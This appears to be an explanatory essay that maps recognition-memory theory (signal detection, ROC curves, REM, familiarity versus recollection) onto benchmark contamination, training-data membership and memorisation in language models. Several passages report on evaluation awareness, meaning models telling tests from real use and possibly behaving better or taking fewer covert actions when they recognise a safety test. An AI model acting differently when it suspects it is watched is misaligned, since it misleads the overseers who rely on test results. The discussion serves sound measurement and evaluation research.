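# Recognition memory theory applied to benchmark contamination and evaluation awareness in language models

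## What contamination, membership and evaluation awareness mean

Recognition memory is the ability to tell something encountered before from something new. Psychologists usually study it by showing people a list of words or pictures and then asking which items on a longer list were on the first. Researchers who test large language models face two problems that look similar. Benchmark contamination is the presence of test items, their answers or close variants in a model's training data, which can inflate its test score. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, which can make its behaviour in a safety test a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. In both cases, researchers try to infer something hidden from how a model responds to text, and they can easily infer too much.

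### How training on a text leaves a trace

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, and spreads the rest over other words. To generate text, the program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats.

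In training, the next token is already known, because the developer feeds in real text. At each position the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$\text{loss}_t = -\log p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_t)$$

If "all" is the true next word, a probability of 0.44 gives a loss of 0.82 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.44), and a probability of 0.9 would give a loss of only 0.11. The loss of a whole text is the average over its tokens. Its log-likelihood is the sum of the same logarithms without the minus sign, so for a text of a given length, low loss is equivalent to high log-likelihood. After each batch of text, a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behavior, in the direction that reduces the loss on that batch.

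Training on a text lowers its loss because it adjusts the model to make those tokens more probable in that order. As intended, it also makes similar text more probable. A low loss can therefore come from exposure to the text or from the text being predictable, and we can't tell which from the loss alone. For example, any competent model will have a low loss on the alphabet, regardless of which pages its developer collected.

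A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, but its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between receiving a prompt and making a prediction, change with every prompt. A researcher with access to the activations can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of them and sorts prompts into two kinds by whether the sum exceeds a cutoff. A probe that works shows that the activations contain the distinction in an easily readable form, but not that the model's output depends on it.

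### How a test item leaks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers, which developers use to score and compare models. GSM8K, for instance, consists of school-maths word problems, and HumanEval of short programming tasks. Suppose a new benchmark of the GSM8K sort includes this invented item:

> A school buys 18 boxes of pencils, with 24 pencils in each box, and shares them equally among 16 classes. How many pencils does each class get?

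The simplest leak occurs when a web crawler copies the benchmark's own files, with the questions and answers together. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists other routes, including blog posts, teaching materials, solution write-ups, and developers who deliberately include test items to raise their leaderboard scores. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and records of online discussion can remain after exact copies are deleted and still point to the answer. For example, a forum post in which a teacher describes the mistakes students made on a question could be enough.

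An item can also leak through its source document. The pencil problem has no source document, but a medical question written from a published case report does. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish this case from leakage of the item itself by asking whether keeping the benchmark secret would have prevented the exposure. Secrecy would have prevented exposure to a copied or translated item, but not to a case report that was online before anyone wrote the question.

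Two related problems fall outside contamination as defined above. First, an agent with web access may look up the answer during the test. Second, the training data may hold so many problems of one pattern that a new one takes hardly any working out. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a model trained on three GSM8K-style questions with one trained on ten thousand, for which the next question is closer to "muscle memory". This second problem is hard to separate from contamination. If the 18 boxes in the pencil problem are changed to 20, it's unclear whether the result is a close variant or just another division problem.

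### Four questions about the pencil problem

Suppose a model answers 27 and somebody suspects contamination. The suspicion could be about any of these:

1. Was the problem in the training data?
2. Can the model reproduce it?
3. Did training on it change the answer?
4. Does the model take the prompt for a test?

**Was it in the training data?** A text that was in the training data is a member, and any other text is a non-member. The exposure count is the number of times training included the text. Membership sounds like a plain matter of record, and it nearly would be if developers published their data and agreed on what counts as the same text. (Is a copy with "classrooms" in place of "classes" the same problem? For most purposes it should be.)

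Membership implies little about performance. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on text with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems from MATH, a competition-maths benchmark, added. In almost every model, a single copy pushed the loss on those problems below the lowest value that the team estimated unlimited training on clean data could reach. Yet with up to ten copies, the models solved about as few problems as models with no exposure. Scores rose sharply only at around 100 copies. So the pencil problem could be a member, with a clearly lower loss, and the model could still get it wrong. The largest of these models had 344 million weights, far fewer than frontier models have, so the figure of 100 probably doesn't apply to them.

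**Can the model reproduce it?** Researchers use "memorisation" in at least two senses here. A training text is extractable if some prompt gets the model to output it. In the commonest version of the test, which Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DE-COP*, list separately as discoverable memorisation, the researcher supplies the beginning of the text and checks whether the model continues with the exact ending. Counterfactual memorisation, which Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, introduced, compares models trained with a text *x* to models trained without it:

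$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}[M(x) \mid x \text{ in training}] - \mathbb{E}[M(x) \mid x \text{ not in training}]$$

Here *M* is the share of next tokens in *x* that a model predicts correctly, and the averages are over many training runs on random subsets of the data. A text can count as memorized in one sense but not the other. If 200 websites carry the pencil problem, a model may recite it perfectly, but removing any one page changes almost nothing, so each page has a counterfactual score near zero. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in news text, where near-identical stock-option notices scored about 0.04 and an unusual report in capital letters scored 0.65.

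Models can also reproduce texts that, on some definitions, were never in their training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected sequences that a model completed word for word, deleted every exact copy from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them, because of near-duplicates, shorter overlapping fragments and predictable patterns such as counting. A stricter filter that also removed partial matches cut the figure to about 1%. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, argue that such results don't discredit extraction as evidence, since near-duplicates are effectively members. The fall from 40% to 1% seems to support them, but membership still depends on a definition somebody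 has to choose.

Cooper and colleagues propose comparing suspect texts with matched controls, which are known non-members chosen in the same way as the suspects and similar in source, format, length and anything else that could affect the score. Ideally, nobody could tell the two groups apart by their text alone, but the team concedes that in practice matching is a best effort. They tested the method on Wikipedia passages with OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data. The model reproduced 7.54% of ten-token endings from passages in its training data. The controls, taken from articles dated after the training cutoff, gave a false-positive rate of 1.84%, so predictability alone would account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. A model could also guess the closing words of the pencil problem, "How many pencils does each class get?"

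The same team also judged that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, because it gave those passages higher probabilities than any comparable passage in a later Dan Brown novel. But the model would reproduce only 12.3% of the book verbatim within 100,000 attempts.

**Did training on it change the answer?** A model that can recite the pencil problem may also be able to multiply and divide, in which case it would have reached 27 anyway. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a Baidu model, wrote out 80.1% of GSM8K's test items, with complete questions and answers, when none of that text was in its prompt. Marking every recited item wrong cut its GSM8K score from 91.21 to 17.21. The same scoring lowered its average across 20 benchmarks from 85.17 to 68.55, which took it from first place to last among four models. The recitation is very strong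 evidence of leakage, but the drop in score is a poor estimate of the leakage's effect, because it is accurate only if the model would have failed every item it could recite. That is hard to believe for school arithmetic.

Measuring the effect of exposure requires testing the same item with and without it. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote four-option tasks whose answers depended on arbitrary facts that a model could not work out by reasoning. Singh then trained two versions of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared the two versions on every task. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points over a chance level of 25%. Rewording the tasks barely changed this gain, whereas rewording the problems in the MATH experiment eliminated the gain there. One plausible explanation is that Singh's models had learned facts they could still use when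 the wording changed, while the MATH models had memorized the exact text. Either way, a check that looks only for verbatim recall could miss a leak that changed the score.

Evaluation awareness here means that a model's outputs or activations distinguish tests from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) traces the first anecdote to Claude 3 Opus, which wrote during a retrieval task that an odd passage might be there "to test if I was paying attention".

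Neither exposure nor its absence settles this question. Give a model a brand-new pencil problem with lettered options and an instruction to reply with a single letter, and it may well classify the prompt as a test, on format alone. Conversely, a parent may paste in a famous GSM8K item and write that their daughter is stuck on it. That item is a member, and nobody is testing anything. The two things can still be linked. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) asked models to separate GSM8K items from real user prompts and sorted their stated reasons into categories, which included memorisation as well as task format. (A comparison like that has an obvious weakness, since a model could do well simply by noticing arithmetic.)

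In its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute distinguishes prompted awareness, where researchers ask the model to classify a transcript, from unprompted awareness, where the model mentions a test without being asked. Such a mention is called verbalised evaluation awareness, and its absence is weak evidence that the model did not recognise the test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), linear probes separated test prompts from real user prompts in the activations of every model, whatever its size, yet more than 93.9% of responses scored zero for verbalised awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) stresses that recognising a test is also distinct from acting on it, and cites earlier work in which only five of twenty-five models showed a gap in compliance of more than one percentage point.

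### Why the differences matter

Which question matters depends on how the answer will be used. Someone choosing between models by their benchmark scores needs to know how exposure to the test items affected those scores. Membership alone is a warning sign, but the score could still be sound.

Privacy and copyright concerns depend mostly on whether a model reproduces its training data. Researchers have extracted phone numbers from language models, which compromises privacy whether or not the numbers helped with a benchmark. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports more than a hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright. A Munich court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of its training pictures.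 Lemley and Cooper expect courts to consider how easily a work can be extracted from a model. Ease of extraction varies widely. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering 95.8% of one book nearly verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but at most 10% in most of its experiments with in-copyright books.

In safety testing, a model may behave well because the situation looks like a test. A developer who saw only the test results would then think the model safer than it is. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that explicit reasoning about being in a test can reduce a model's covert actions, and that suppressing such reasoning can increase them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tracks how often its model mentions being in a test, but warns that a lack of such remarks is no evidence that the model is unaware of being tested.

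Psychologists have had to separate similar questions about human memory. Someone may correctly feel that a face is familiar without being able to say from where, or find a stranger familiar because of a resemblance. Signal detection theory separately measures how well an observer can tell old items from new ones and how readily the observer says "old". Dual-process models distinguish a feeling of familiarity from the recollection of a particular encounter. Zhang and colleagues have already borrowed from psychology, drawing on the distinction between episodic memory, for individual events, and semantic memory, for general knowledge, to frame counterfactual memorisation. But language models differ from the people in recognition experiments, so the borrowed vocabulary could just as easily hide the differences between the four questions as help to keep them apart.

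## Signal detection theory: telling old items from new ones

The usual recognition memory experiment has two phases. In the study phase, a participant looks at a list of items, such as 25 faces picked at random from a database. In the test phase, the participant sees the same 25 faces mixed with 25 new ones from the same database, one at a time, and judges each face "old" or "new". Psychologists call the new faces lures.

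An "old" response to an old item is a hit, and an "old" response to a lure is a false alarm. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of old items that produce hits, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of lures that produce false alarms. The hit rate alone is no evidence of memory. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a participant who says "old" to all 25 studied faces. The participant could have a superb memory, or could have complete amnesia and say "old" to everything. Only the responses to lures would distinguish the two cases.

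### Two distributions and a criterion

Signal detection theory took its modern form in the early 1950s, from work in statistics and the psychology of perception. Applied to memory, the theory assumes that each test item produces some amount of memory strength. Studying a face raises its strength on average, but the participant may have barely glanced at one of the studied faces, and a lure may resemble a friend. So the strengths of old items and lures form two overlapping bell curves, with the old items' curve further to the right. Because of the overlap, even a careful participant makes mistakes. The best strategy is to set a criterion and say "old" to every item whose strength exceeds it. *H* is the area under the old items' curve to the right of the criterion, and *F* is the same area under the lure curve.

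In the simplest version of the theory, both curves are normal distributions with the same standard deviation. The two rates are then enough to reconstruct the whole picture. The function *z* turns a rate into a number of standard deviations, so that *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.8) is 0.84 and *z*(0.2) is −0.84. Sensitivity, *d'*, is the distance between the means of the two curves, and *c* is the position of the criterion relative to the point midway between them:

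$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

A negative *c* means that the participant says "old" readily, and a positive *c* that they are cautious.

Take a participant with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20. Then *d'* is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68, and *c* is 0. Now suppose that the same participant, with the same memories, becomes laxer or stricter by one standard deviation:

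| Criterion | *c* | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | "Old" responses | Correct responses | *d'* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | −1 | 0.967 | 0.563 | 77% | 70% | 1.68 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 50% | 80% | 1.68 |
| Strict | 1 | 0.437 | 0.033 | 23% | 70% | 1.68 |

Accuracy drops by ten points whether the participant becomes more or less cautious, although they remember exactly as much as before. Someone who compared these rows by percentage correct would mistake a difference in caution for a difference in memory.

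The ratio of hits to false alarms is even worse, ranging from 1.7 in the lax row to 13 in the strict one. For decades, researchers used this ratio to compare ways of running police line-ups, and by that measure showing witnesses the faces one at a time looked better than showing them all at once. Many police departments changed their procedures as a result. *Measuring memory is harder than you think* (Brady, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) describes later analyses that separated memory from caution and found that showing the faces all at once was, if anything, better.

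*z* is infinite for a rate of exactly 0 or 1, and such rates are common in short tests. The usual fix for a perfect hit rate is to subtract half a hit, so 25 out of 25 becomes 24.5 out of 25, or 0.98. If many participants need this correction, the test was too easy or too short.

Sliding the criterion from one end of the scale to the other gives a hit rate for every possible false-alarm rate. The plot of one against the other is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. The area under it, the AUROC, is 0.5 for an observer at chance and 1 for a perfect one. With equal variances,

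$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the inverse of *z* and turns standard deviations back into a rate. For the participant in the table, this is Φ(1.19), or about 0.88, whichever row we start from.

### Confidence ratings and lopsided curves

An old/new test gives a single point on the ROC. To get more points, researchers ask for confidence ratings, usually on a six-step scale from "sure new" to "sure old". They first count only the "sure old" responses as "old", which gives the hit and false-alarm rates of a very strict participant. Counting the next step down as "old" too gives the rates of a slightly less strict participant, and continuing down the scale this way gives five points in all.

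The extra points can reverse a conclusion. Brady and colleagues describe two fictional people, Tim and John, whose numbers resemble real data. Each sees 1,000 objects and is then tested on them along with 1,000 lures. Tim has 900 hits and 500 false alarms, and John has 800 hits and 150 false alarms. That makes *d'* 1.28 for Tim and 1.88 for John, so John seems to have the better memory. But Tim was saying "old" even to weak memories. If he had said it only to fairly strong ones, he would have had 850 hits and 100 false alarms, which is better than John on both counts. Computing *d'* separately from each of Tim's five points gives values between 0.97 and 2.32, even though his memories are the same throughout.

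The formula for *d'* fails here because it assumes that old items and lures vary equally in strength. Plotting *z*(*H*) against *z*(*F*) checks this assumption. If both distributions are normal, the points fall on a straight line, called the z-ROC, whose slope is the lures' standard deviation divided by the old items'. Equal variances would give a slope of 1, but in people the slope is usually about 0.8. In *Testing global memory models using ROC curves*, Ratcliff, Sheu and Gronlund (1992) found roughly that value whether participants had studied the words briefly or at length, although longer study greatly improved their performance.

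The slope isn't always so stable. *Receiver-Operating Characteristics in Recognition Memory* (Yonelinas, 1994) reports an experiment in which six people each completed six sessions of about 40 minutes. They studied a pair of word lists and then rated, on a six-step scale, whether each test word had been in either list. Memory was better with six words per list (hit rate 0.85, false-alarm rate 0.08) than with 18 (0.76 and 0.16). The short lists also produced a more lopsided curve, with a z-ROC slope of 0.53 compared with 0.71 for the long lists. The z-ROC intercept (the value of *z*(*H*) where *F* is 0.5) was 1.88 for the short lists and 1.49 for the long ones.

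The most common repair is the unequal-variance model. It keeps the normal distributions but gives the old items their own standard deviation, σ, in units of the lures'. If the old items' mean is μ standard deviations above the lures', then

$$z(H) = \frac{\mu + z(F)}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2}}\right)$$

A slope of 0.8 corresponds to a σ of 1.25. Under this model, Yonelinas's slopes and intercepts imply an AUROC of about 0.95 for the short lists and 0.89 for the long ones.

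The extra variance matters most when few false alarms are acceptable. *Does ROC asymmetry reverse when detecting new stimuli?* illustrates the two models with a μ of 1.25 and a σ of either 1 or 1.3. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the hit rate is 14% with equal variances and 20% with unequal ones. At 50%, the order reverses, and the hit rates are 89% with equal variances and 83% with unequal ones. A single *d'* or AUROC does not show that, when old items vary a lot, a minority of them stand out clearly while others look no different from lures.

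It's less clear why old items vary more. One explanation is that people learn some items on a list better than others, so study strengthens items unevenly. Spanton and Berry (2020, *The unequal variance signal-detection model of recognition memory*) tried to increase this unevenness in three experiments, for instance by varying how long each word stayed on the screen, and found no support for the explanation. In a follow-up (2022, *Does variability in recognition memory scale with mean memory strength*), they found that the old items' variance mostly rose with their average strength. The main rival to the unequal-variance model is Yonelinas's account, in which people recollect some old items outright and judge the rest by familiarity. Jang, Wixted and Huber (*Testing Signal-Detection Models of Yes/No and Two-Alternative Forced-Choice Recognition Memory*) compared the two across different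 kinds of test and found that the unequal-variance model fitted better. The greater variance of old items is a robust finding, at least for words in long-term memory. Chen, Heathcote and colleagues (2023, *Greater target or lure variability?*) cite only two exceptions from earlier work, a short-term memory task and an eyewitness task.

### Deciding by odds

The criterion can also be set on odds instead of strength. The likelihood ratio for a given strength is the probability of getting that strength from an old item divided by the probability of getting it from a lure. On a graph, this is the height of the old curve divided by the height of the lure curve at that strength. Multiplying the ratio by the odds that an item is old before its strength is known gives the odds that it is old once its strength is known. To make as few mistakes as possible, an observer should say "old" when these final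 odds are above 1.

When half the test items are old, the prior odds are 1, so the best criterion is where the two curves cross. With equal variances, this is the midpoint, *c* = 0. When old items are rare, the best criterion is much stricter. If only one item in ten is old and *d'* is still 1.68, only 31% of "old" responses at the neutral criterion would be correct, because lures greatly outnumber old items. A *c* of about 1.3 minimizes mistakes. At that criterion, 69% of "old" responses are correct, but the observer catches only 32% of the old items.

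Kinds of items that produce more hits usually also produce fewer false alarms. Psychologists call this the mirror effect, and it is easier to explain if people judge items by odds rather than raw strength. *Déjà vu experiences in healthy subjects are unrelated to laboratory tests* gives typical figures for words. Rare words had a hit rate of 0.879 and a false-alarm rate of 0.208, compared with 0.757 and 0.310 for common words. People's own names are an extreme case. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* describes an experiment in which participants were unusually confident both when they correctly said their name had been on a list and when they correctly said it hadn't. When it was absent, they could reason that they would have remembered it.

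Longer study also produces a mirror effect. The drop in false alarms is odd, because the lures are unstudied and are the same sort of words after a long study phase as after a short one. Criss (2009) sets out two explanations. People who have learned a list well may require more strength before they say "old", which moves the criterion. Or lures may produce less strength when they are compared with well-learned memories, which moves the lure distribution. Under either explanation, the false-alarm rate from one condition can't be substituted for the rate in another.

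Shiffrin and Steyvers (1997), in *A model for recognition memory*, built a model called REM (for "retrieving effectively from memory") that produces mirror effects without moving the criterion. REM represents a word as a list of numbers, each the value of a feature. Low values are more common than high ones. Studying a word leaves a trace, an incomplete copy with occasional errors. At test, the model compares the word with every trace and computes a likelihood ratio for each. This ratio is the probability of the observed matches and mismatches if the trace came from this word, divided by their probability if it came from another word. The average of these ratios is the odds that the word is old, and the model responds "old" if the odds are above 1. Shiffrin and Steyvers identify these odds with the feeling of familiarity.

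Their worked example has two studied words with four features each. The first word, (6, 1, 1, 3), leaves the trace (–, 1, –, 3), where a dash marks a feature that the model failed to store. The second, (3, 2, 1, 1), leaves the trace (2, 2, 1, –), whose first value is a copying error. The model copies a stored feature correctly with a probability of 0.7. Each mismatch multiplies a trace's ratio by 0.3. Each match multiplies it by

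$$\frac{0.7 + 0.3\,b}{b}$$

where *b* is how often that value occurs in general. The value 1 has a *b* of 0.4, so matching it multiplies the ratio by only 2.05. The value 3 has a *b* of 0.144, and matching it multiplies the ratio by 5.16.

| Test word | Ratio for first trace | Ratio for second trace | Odds | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lure (2, 3, 4, 3) | 0.3 × 5.16 = 1.55 | 3.22 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.29 | 0.92 | "New" |
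| Studied word (6, 1, 1, 3) | 2.05 × 5.16 = 10.58 | 0.3 × 0.3 × 2.05 = 0.18 | 5.38 | "Old" |

The lure happens to match the first trace on a fairly rare value, so that trace alone would favour calling the lure "old". Averaging over both traces corrects for this chance match.

In REM, rare words have rarer features, so a match counts for more when a rare word is old, and accidental matches are less common when it is a lure. Rare words therefore get more hits and fewer false alarms at the same criterion. Longer study stores more features in each trace, which makes mismatches with other words more obvious and lowers the lures' odds, as in Criss's second explanation. REM also produces lopsided curves, with a z-ROC slope of 0.72 in a simulation of 20-word lists. Shiffrin and Steyvers picked the model's settings by hand to get roughly realistic results, so these simulations show that REM can produce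 the right patterns, not that it fits the data exactly.

A match on a very common feature is poor evidence that an item was studied, just as a language model's low loss on the alphabet is poor evidence that it was trained on a particular copy. REM corrects for this by dividing by how well the item would have matched if it had not been studied. Some methods for detecting training data make the same kind of correction using a second language model.

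### Lures from the same population

Every quantity so far compares old items with lures, so the two sets must be comparable apart from whether they were studied. The figures for rare and common words show what happens when they aren't. Suppose a researcher wrongly believes that the common lures were on the study list, and uses the rare lures to measure false alarms. The "hit rate" is then 0.310 and the false-alarm rate 0.208, which gives a *d'* of 0.32 and an AUROC of 0.59. These values suggest weak but real memory, even though none of the words was on the list. The whole effect comes from the difference between common and rare words, so testing more words would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong answer.

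The error can also hide real memory, if the lures are a kind of item that draws more false alarms. Estimating sensitivity therefore requires lures from the same population as the old items, for language models as much as for people. Brady and colleagues point out that we can never measure memory for things people have seen, only the difference between their memory for those things and for things they haven't seen. They add that each hit rate needs its own false-alarm rate, so an experimenter who tests several kinds of old item against one common pool of lures can't compute a valid *d'* for any of them.

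The matched controls that Cooper and colleagues recommend are lures in this sense. For the pencil problem, they could be unpublished problems by the same writers. Problems from a different benchmark would not be suitable, even if they were certainly new to the model.

### Forced choice

In a two-alternative forced-choice test, the participant sees an old item and a lure side by side and must pick the old one. The participant picks whichever item feels stronger, without having to decide how much strength is enough to call an item old. A lax person and a strict person with the same memories should therefore pick the same item.

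In forced choice, the participant is right whenever the old item's strength exceeds the lure's. With equal variances, the difference between the two strengths has a mean of *d'* and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of independent quantities add. The probability that the difference is positive is therefore Φ(*d'*/√2), which is also the formula for the AUROC. The participant with a *d'* of 1.68 would get 88% right, compared with 80% at best in an old/new test with equal numbers of old items and lures.

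Forced-choice accuracy equals AUROC even when the strength distributions aren't normal, because the area under any ROC is the probability that a random old item is stronger than a random lure. Brady and colleagues recommend forced choice as the default for anyone who only wants to know which of two memories is better. In their simulated tests, Tim scored 87.8% and John 78.9%, so forced choice ranked them correctly without ratings or assumptions about the shape of the curves.

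Forced choice doesn't remove every bias. Some participants favour the item on the left, and eye-tracking has shown that some respond without looking at both items. Experimenters should therefore put the old item on each side equally often and check the responses for a side preference. Forced choice also doesn't correct for badly chosen lures. If each pair consisted of an unstudied common word and an unstudied rare one, participants would pick the common word about 59% of the time, based on the figures above.

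### Does memory come in degrees?

Signal detection theory assumes that memory strength is continuous, whereas threshold models assume discrete memory states. *The simultaneous recognition of multiple words* describes the two-high-threshold model, in which a participant detects that an old item is old, detects that a lure is new, or has no useful information and guesses. In this model, a lax participant is just someone who guesses "old" more often.

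A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates can't distinguish signal detection theory from the threshold model. The participant with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20 could equally be someone who detects 60% of items of each kind and guesses "old" on half of the others. If this person becomes more cautious and guesses "old" on only 10% of undetected items, the threshold model predicts a false-alarm rate of 0.04 and a hit rate of 0.64. At the same false-alarm rate, signal detection theory with equal variances predicts a hit rate of only 0.47. More generally, the threshold model predicts a straight ROC, while signal detection theory predicts a curved one.

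Human ROCs from confidence ratings are usually curved. Defenders of threshold models can reply that the ratings cause the curve, since a straight ROC would bend if people sometimes gave low ratings to items they had detected. Brady and colleagues answer with data from short-term memory, where people used only the extreme ratings when they had one item to remember, but often used the middle of the scale when they had six. We'd expect this if ratings track memory strength, but it is hard to explain if people scatter their ratings carelessly.

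The evidence on whether recognition memory is continuous or discrete is mixed. According to *Stimulus Effects and the Mediation of Recognition Memory*, memory looks continuous when people rank items by how likely they are to be old, but some old/new and forced-choice data with confidence ratings look more like the product of discrete states. In *Testing the foundations of signal detection theory in recognition memory*, Kellen, Winiger and colleagues (2021) later tested the theory's basic properties directly, including the absence of thresholds, and concluded that it has a strong empirical foundation. That seems enough to justify signal detection theory as the default model of human recognition memory.

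The dispute hardly arises for a language model's loss, because the loss is a continuous number that a researcher with access to the model's probabilities can measure directly. It could arise again when the only evidence is the model's "yes" or "no" when asked whether it has seen a text before.

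## Familiarity, recollection and mistakes about the source of a memory

Signal detection theory gives each test item a single strength. Many psychologists think people can also recognise things by recalling details of an earlier occasion. The standard illustration comes from George Mandler's 1980 paper *Recognizing*, and *The effect of intrinsic image memorability on recollection and familiarity* retells it. You see a man on a bus and are sure you know him, but you can't think from where. At this point he is only familiar. If you then search your memory and realise he's the butcher from the local supermarket, you have recollected him. Mandler's later review, *Familiarity Breeds Attempts*, describes this as the difference between knowing that you have met something before and knowing what it was.

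Familiarity can be strong, since you were sure from the start that you had seen the man before. But the feeling contains no information about its source, so anyone who has only the feeling must guess what caused it.

### A model with both processes

Yonelinas turned this idea into a model of ROC curves in 1994. Familiarity in the model follows equal-variance signal detection theory. Recollection either succeeds or fails. With probability *R*, the participant retrieves something about the study event, such as the word's having come first on the list, and confidently says "old" however strict the criterion is. If the two processes are independent,

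$$H = R + (1 - R)\,\Phi(d' - c) \qquad\qquad F = \Phi(-c)$$

Here *c* is the distance of the criterion from the lures' mean, not from the midpoint between the two curves, and *d'* measures only familiarity. *R* doesn't appear in the false-alarm rate because a lure has no study event to recollect.

Take an *R* of 0.3, a *d'* of 0.8 and a *c* of 1. Familiarity alone would carry Φ(−0.2), or 42%, of old items past the criterion. It gets to decide only the 70% that the participant doesn't recollect, so *H* is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.42, or about 0.59. *F* is Φ(−1), or about 0.16. The last column of this table gives the value that the ordinary formula, *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), would produce for the same person at three criteria:

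| *c* | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 1.70 |

Memory seems to improve as the person becomes stricter, although the memories have not changed. The hit rate never falls below 30%. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this person would recognize 31% of the old items, whereas someone with no recollection and a *d'* of 1.24 would recognize about 3%.

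Recollection therefore makes the ROC lopsided. In Yonelinas's illustration, raising *R* from 0.33 to 0.67 while familiarity stays at a *d'* of 0.42 lowers the z-ROC slope from 0.79 to 0.58. Raising both, *R* to 0.50 and familiarity to 0.94, leaves the slope at 0.79. Longer study improves memory without changing the slope, as Ratcliff and colleagues found, while shorter lists improve memory and lower the slope. Recollection could explain this difference if longer study strengthens both processes and shorter lists mainly strengthen recollection.

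### Setting the two processes against each other

Testing that explanation requires measuring recollection and familiarity separately. Larry Jacoby's 1991 process dissociation procedure does this by comparing a test in which the two processes favour the same response with one in which they favour opposite responses. In Yonelinas's version, participants study two lists of words, one after the other, and then answer either "Was this word in List 1?" or "Was this word in List 2?"

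Consider a word from List 1. When the question is about List 1 (the inclusion test), familiarity and recollection both lead to "yes". When the question is about List 2 (the exclusion test), familiarity still leads to "yes", but someone who recollects the word's list will say "no". If *f* is the probability that the word's familiarity exceeds the criterion, then

$$\text{Inclusion} = R + (1-R)f \qquad\qquad \text{Exclusion} = (1-R)f$$

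Subtracting the second rate from the first gives *R*, and dividing the exclusion rate by 1 − *R* gives *f*.

Yonelinas ran three experiments with this procedure. Six people, including Yonelinas, took part in the first, which compared lists of 10 and 30 words. The second, whose slopes appeared earlier, used lists of 6 and 18 words. In the third, 16 undergraduates studied pairs of words for one or three seconds each. Yonelinas used the estimates of *R* and *f* to predict the slope of each ROC and compared the prediction with the slope from the confidence ratings.

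| Condition | Inclusion | Exclusion | *R* | *f* | Predicted slope | Observed slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-word lists | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 30-word lists | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 6-word lists | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 18-word lists | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 1 second per pair | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
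| 3 seconds per pair | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Longer lists reduced recollection but barely affected familiarity, while longer study increased both. The slopes changed with list length but not with study time, as the model predicts. This is impressive because the predictions are based only on an inclusion score, an exclusion score and a false-alarm rate. However, the observed slope was lower than predicted in all six conditions, so people's curves were slightly more asymmetrical than expected. One possible reason is that familiarity varies more for old items than for lures.

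The estimates also depend heavily on the assumption of independence. If every word a participant recollects is also familiar, *f* in the first experiment would be 0.78 for short lists and 0.70 for long ones. If recollected words are never familiar, it would be 0.22 and 0.30. Longer lists therefore lower familiarity under the first assumption, raise it under the second and leave it unchanged under independence, even though the responses are the same.

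The procedure can also miscount recollection in two ways. A participant may remember coughing when a word appeared, which is a real detail of the study event but doesn't identify the list, so the procedure would wrongly count that memory as familiarity. A participant might also reason that a very familiar word was probably in the more recent list, which would inflate the estimate of recollection. Yonelinas looked for signs of this strategy in the false-alarm rates and found differences of only 0.01 to 0.03 between the two questions.

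### Remembering and knowing

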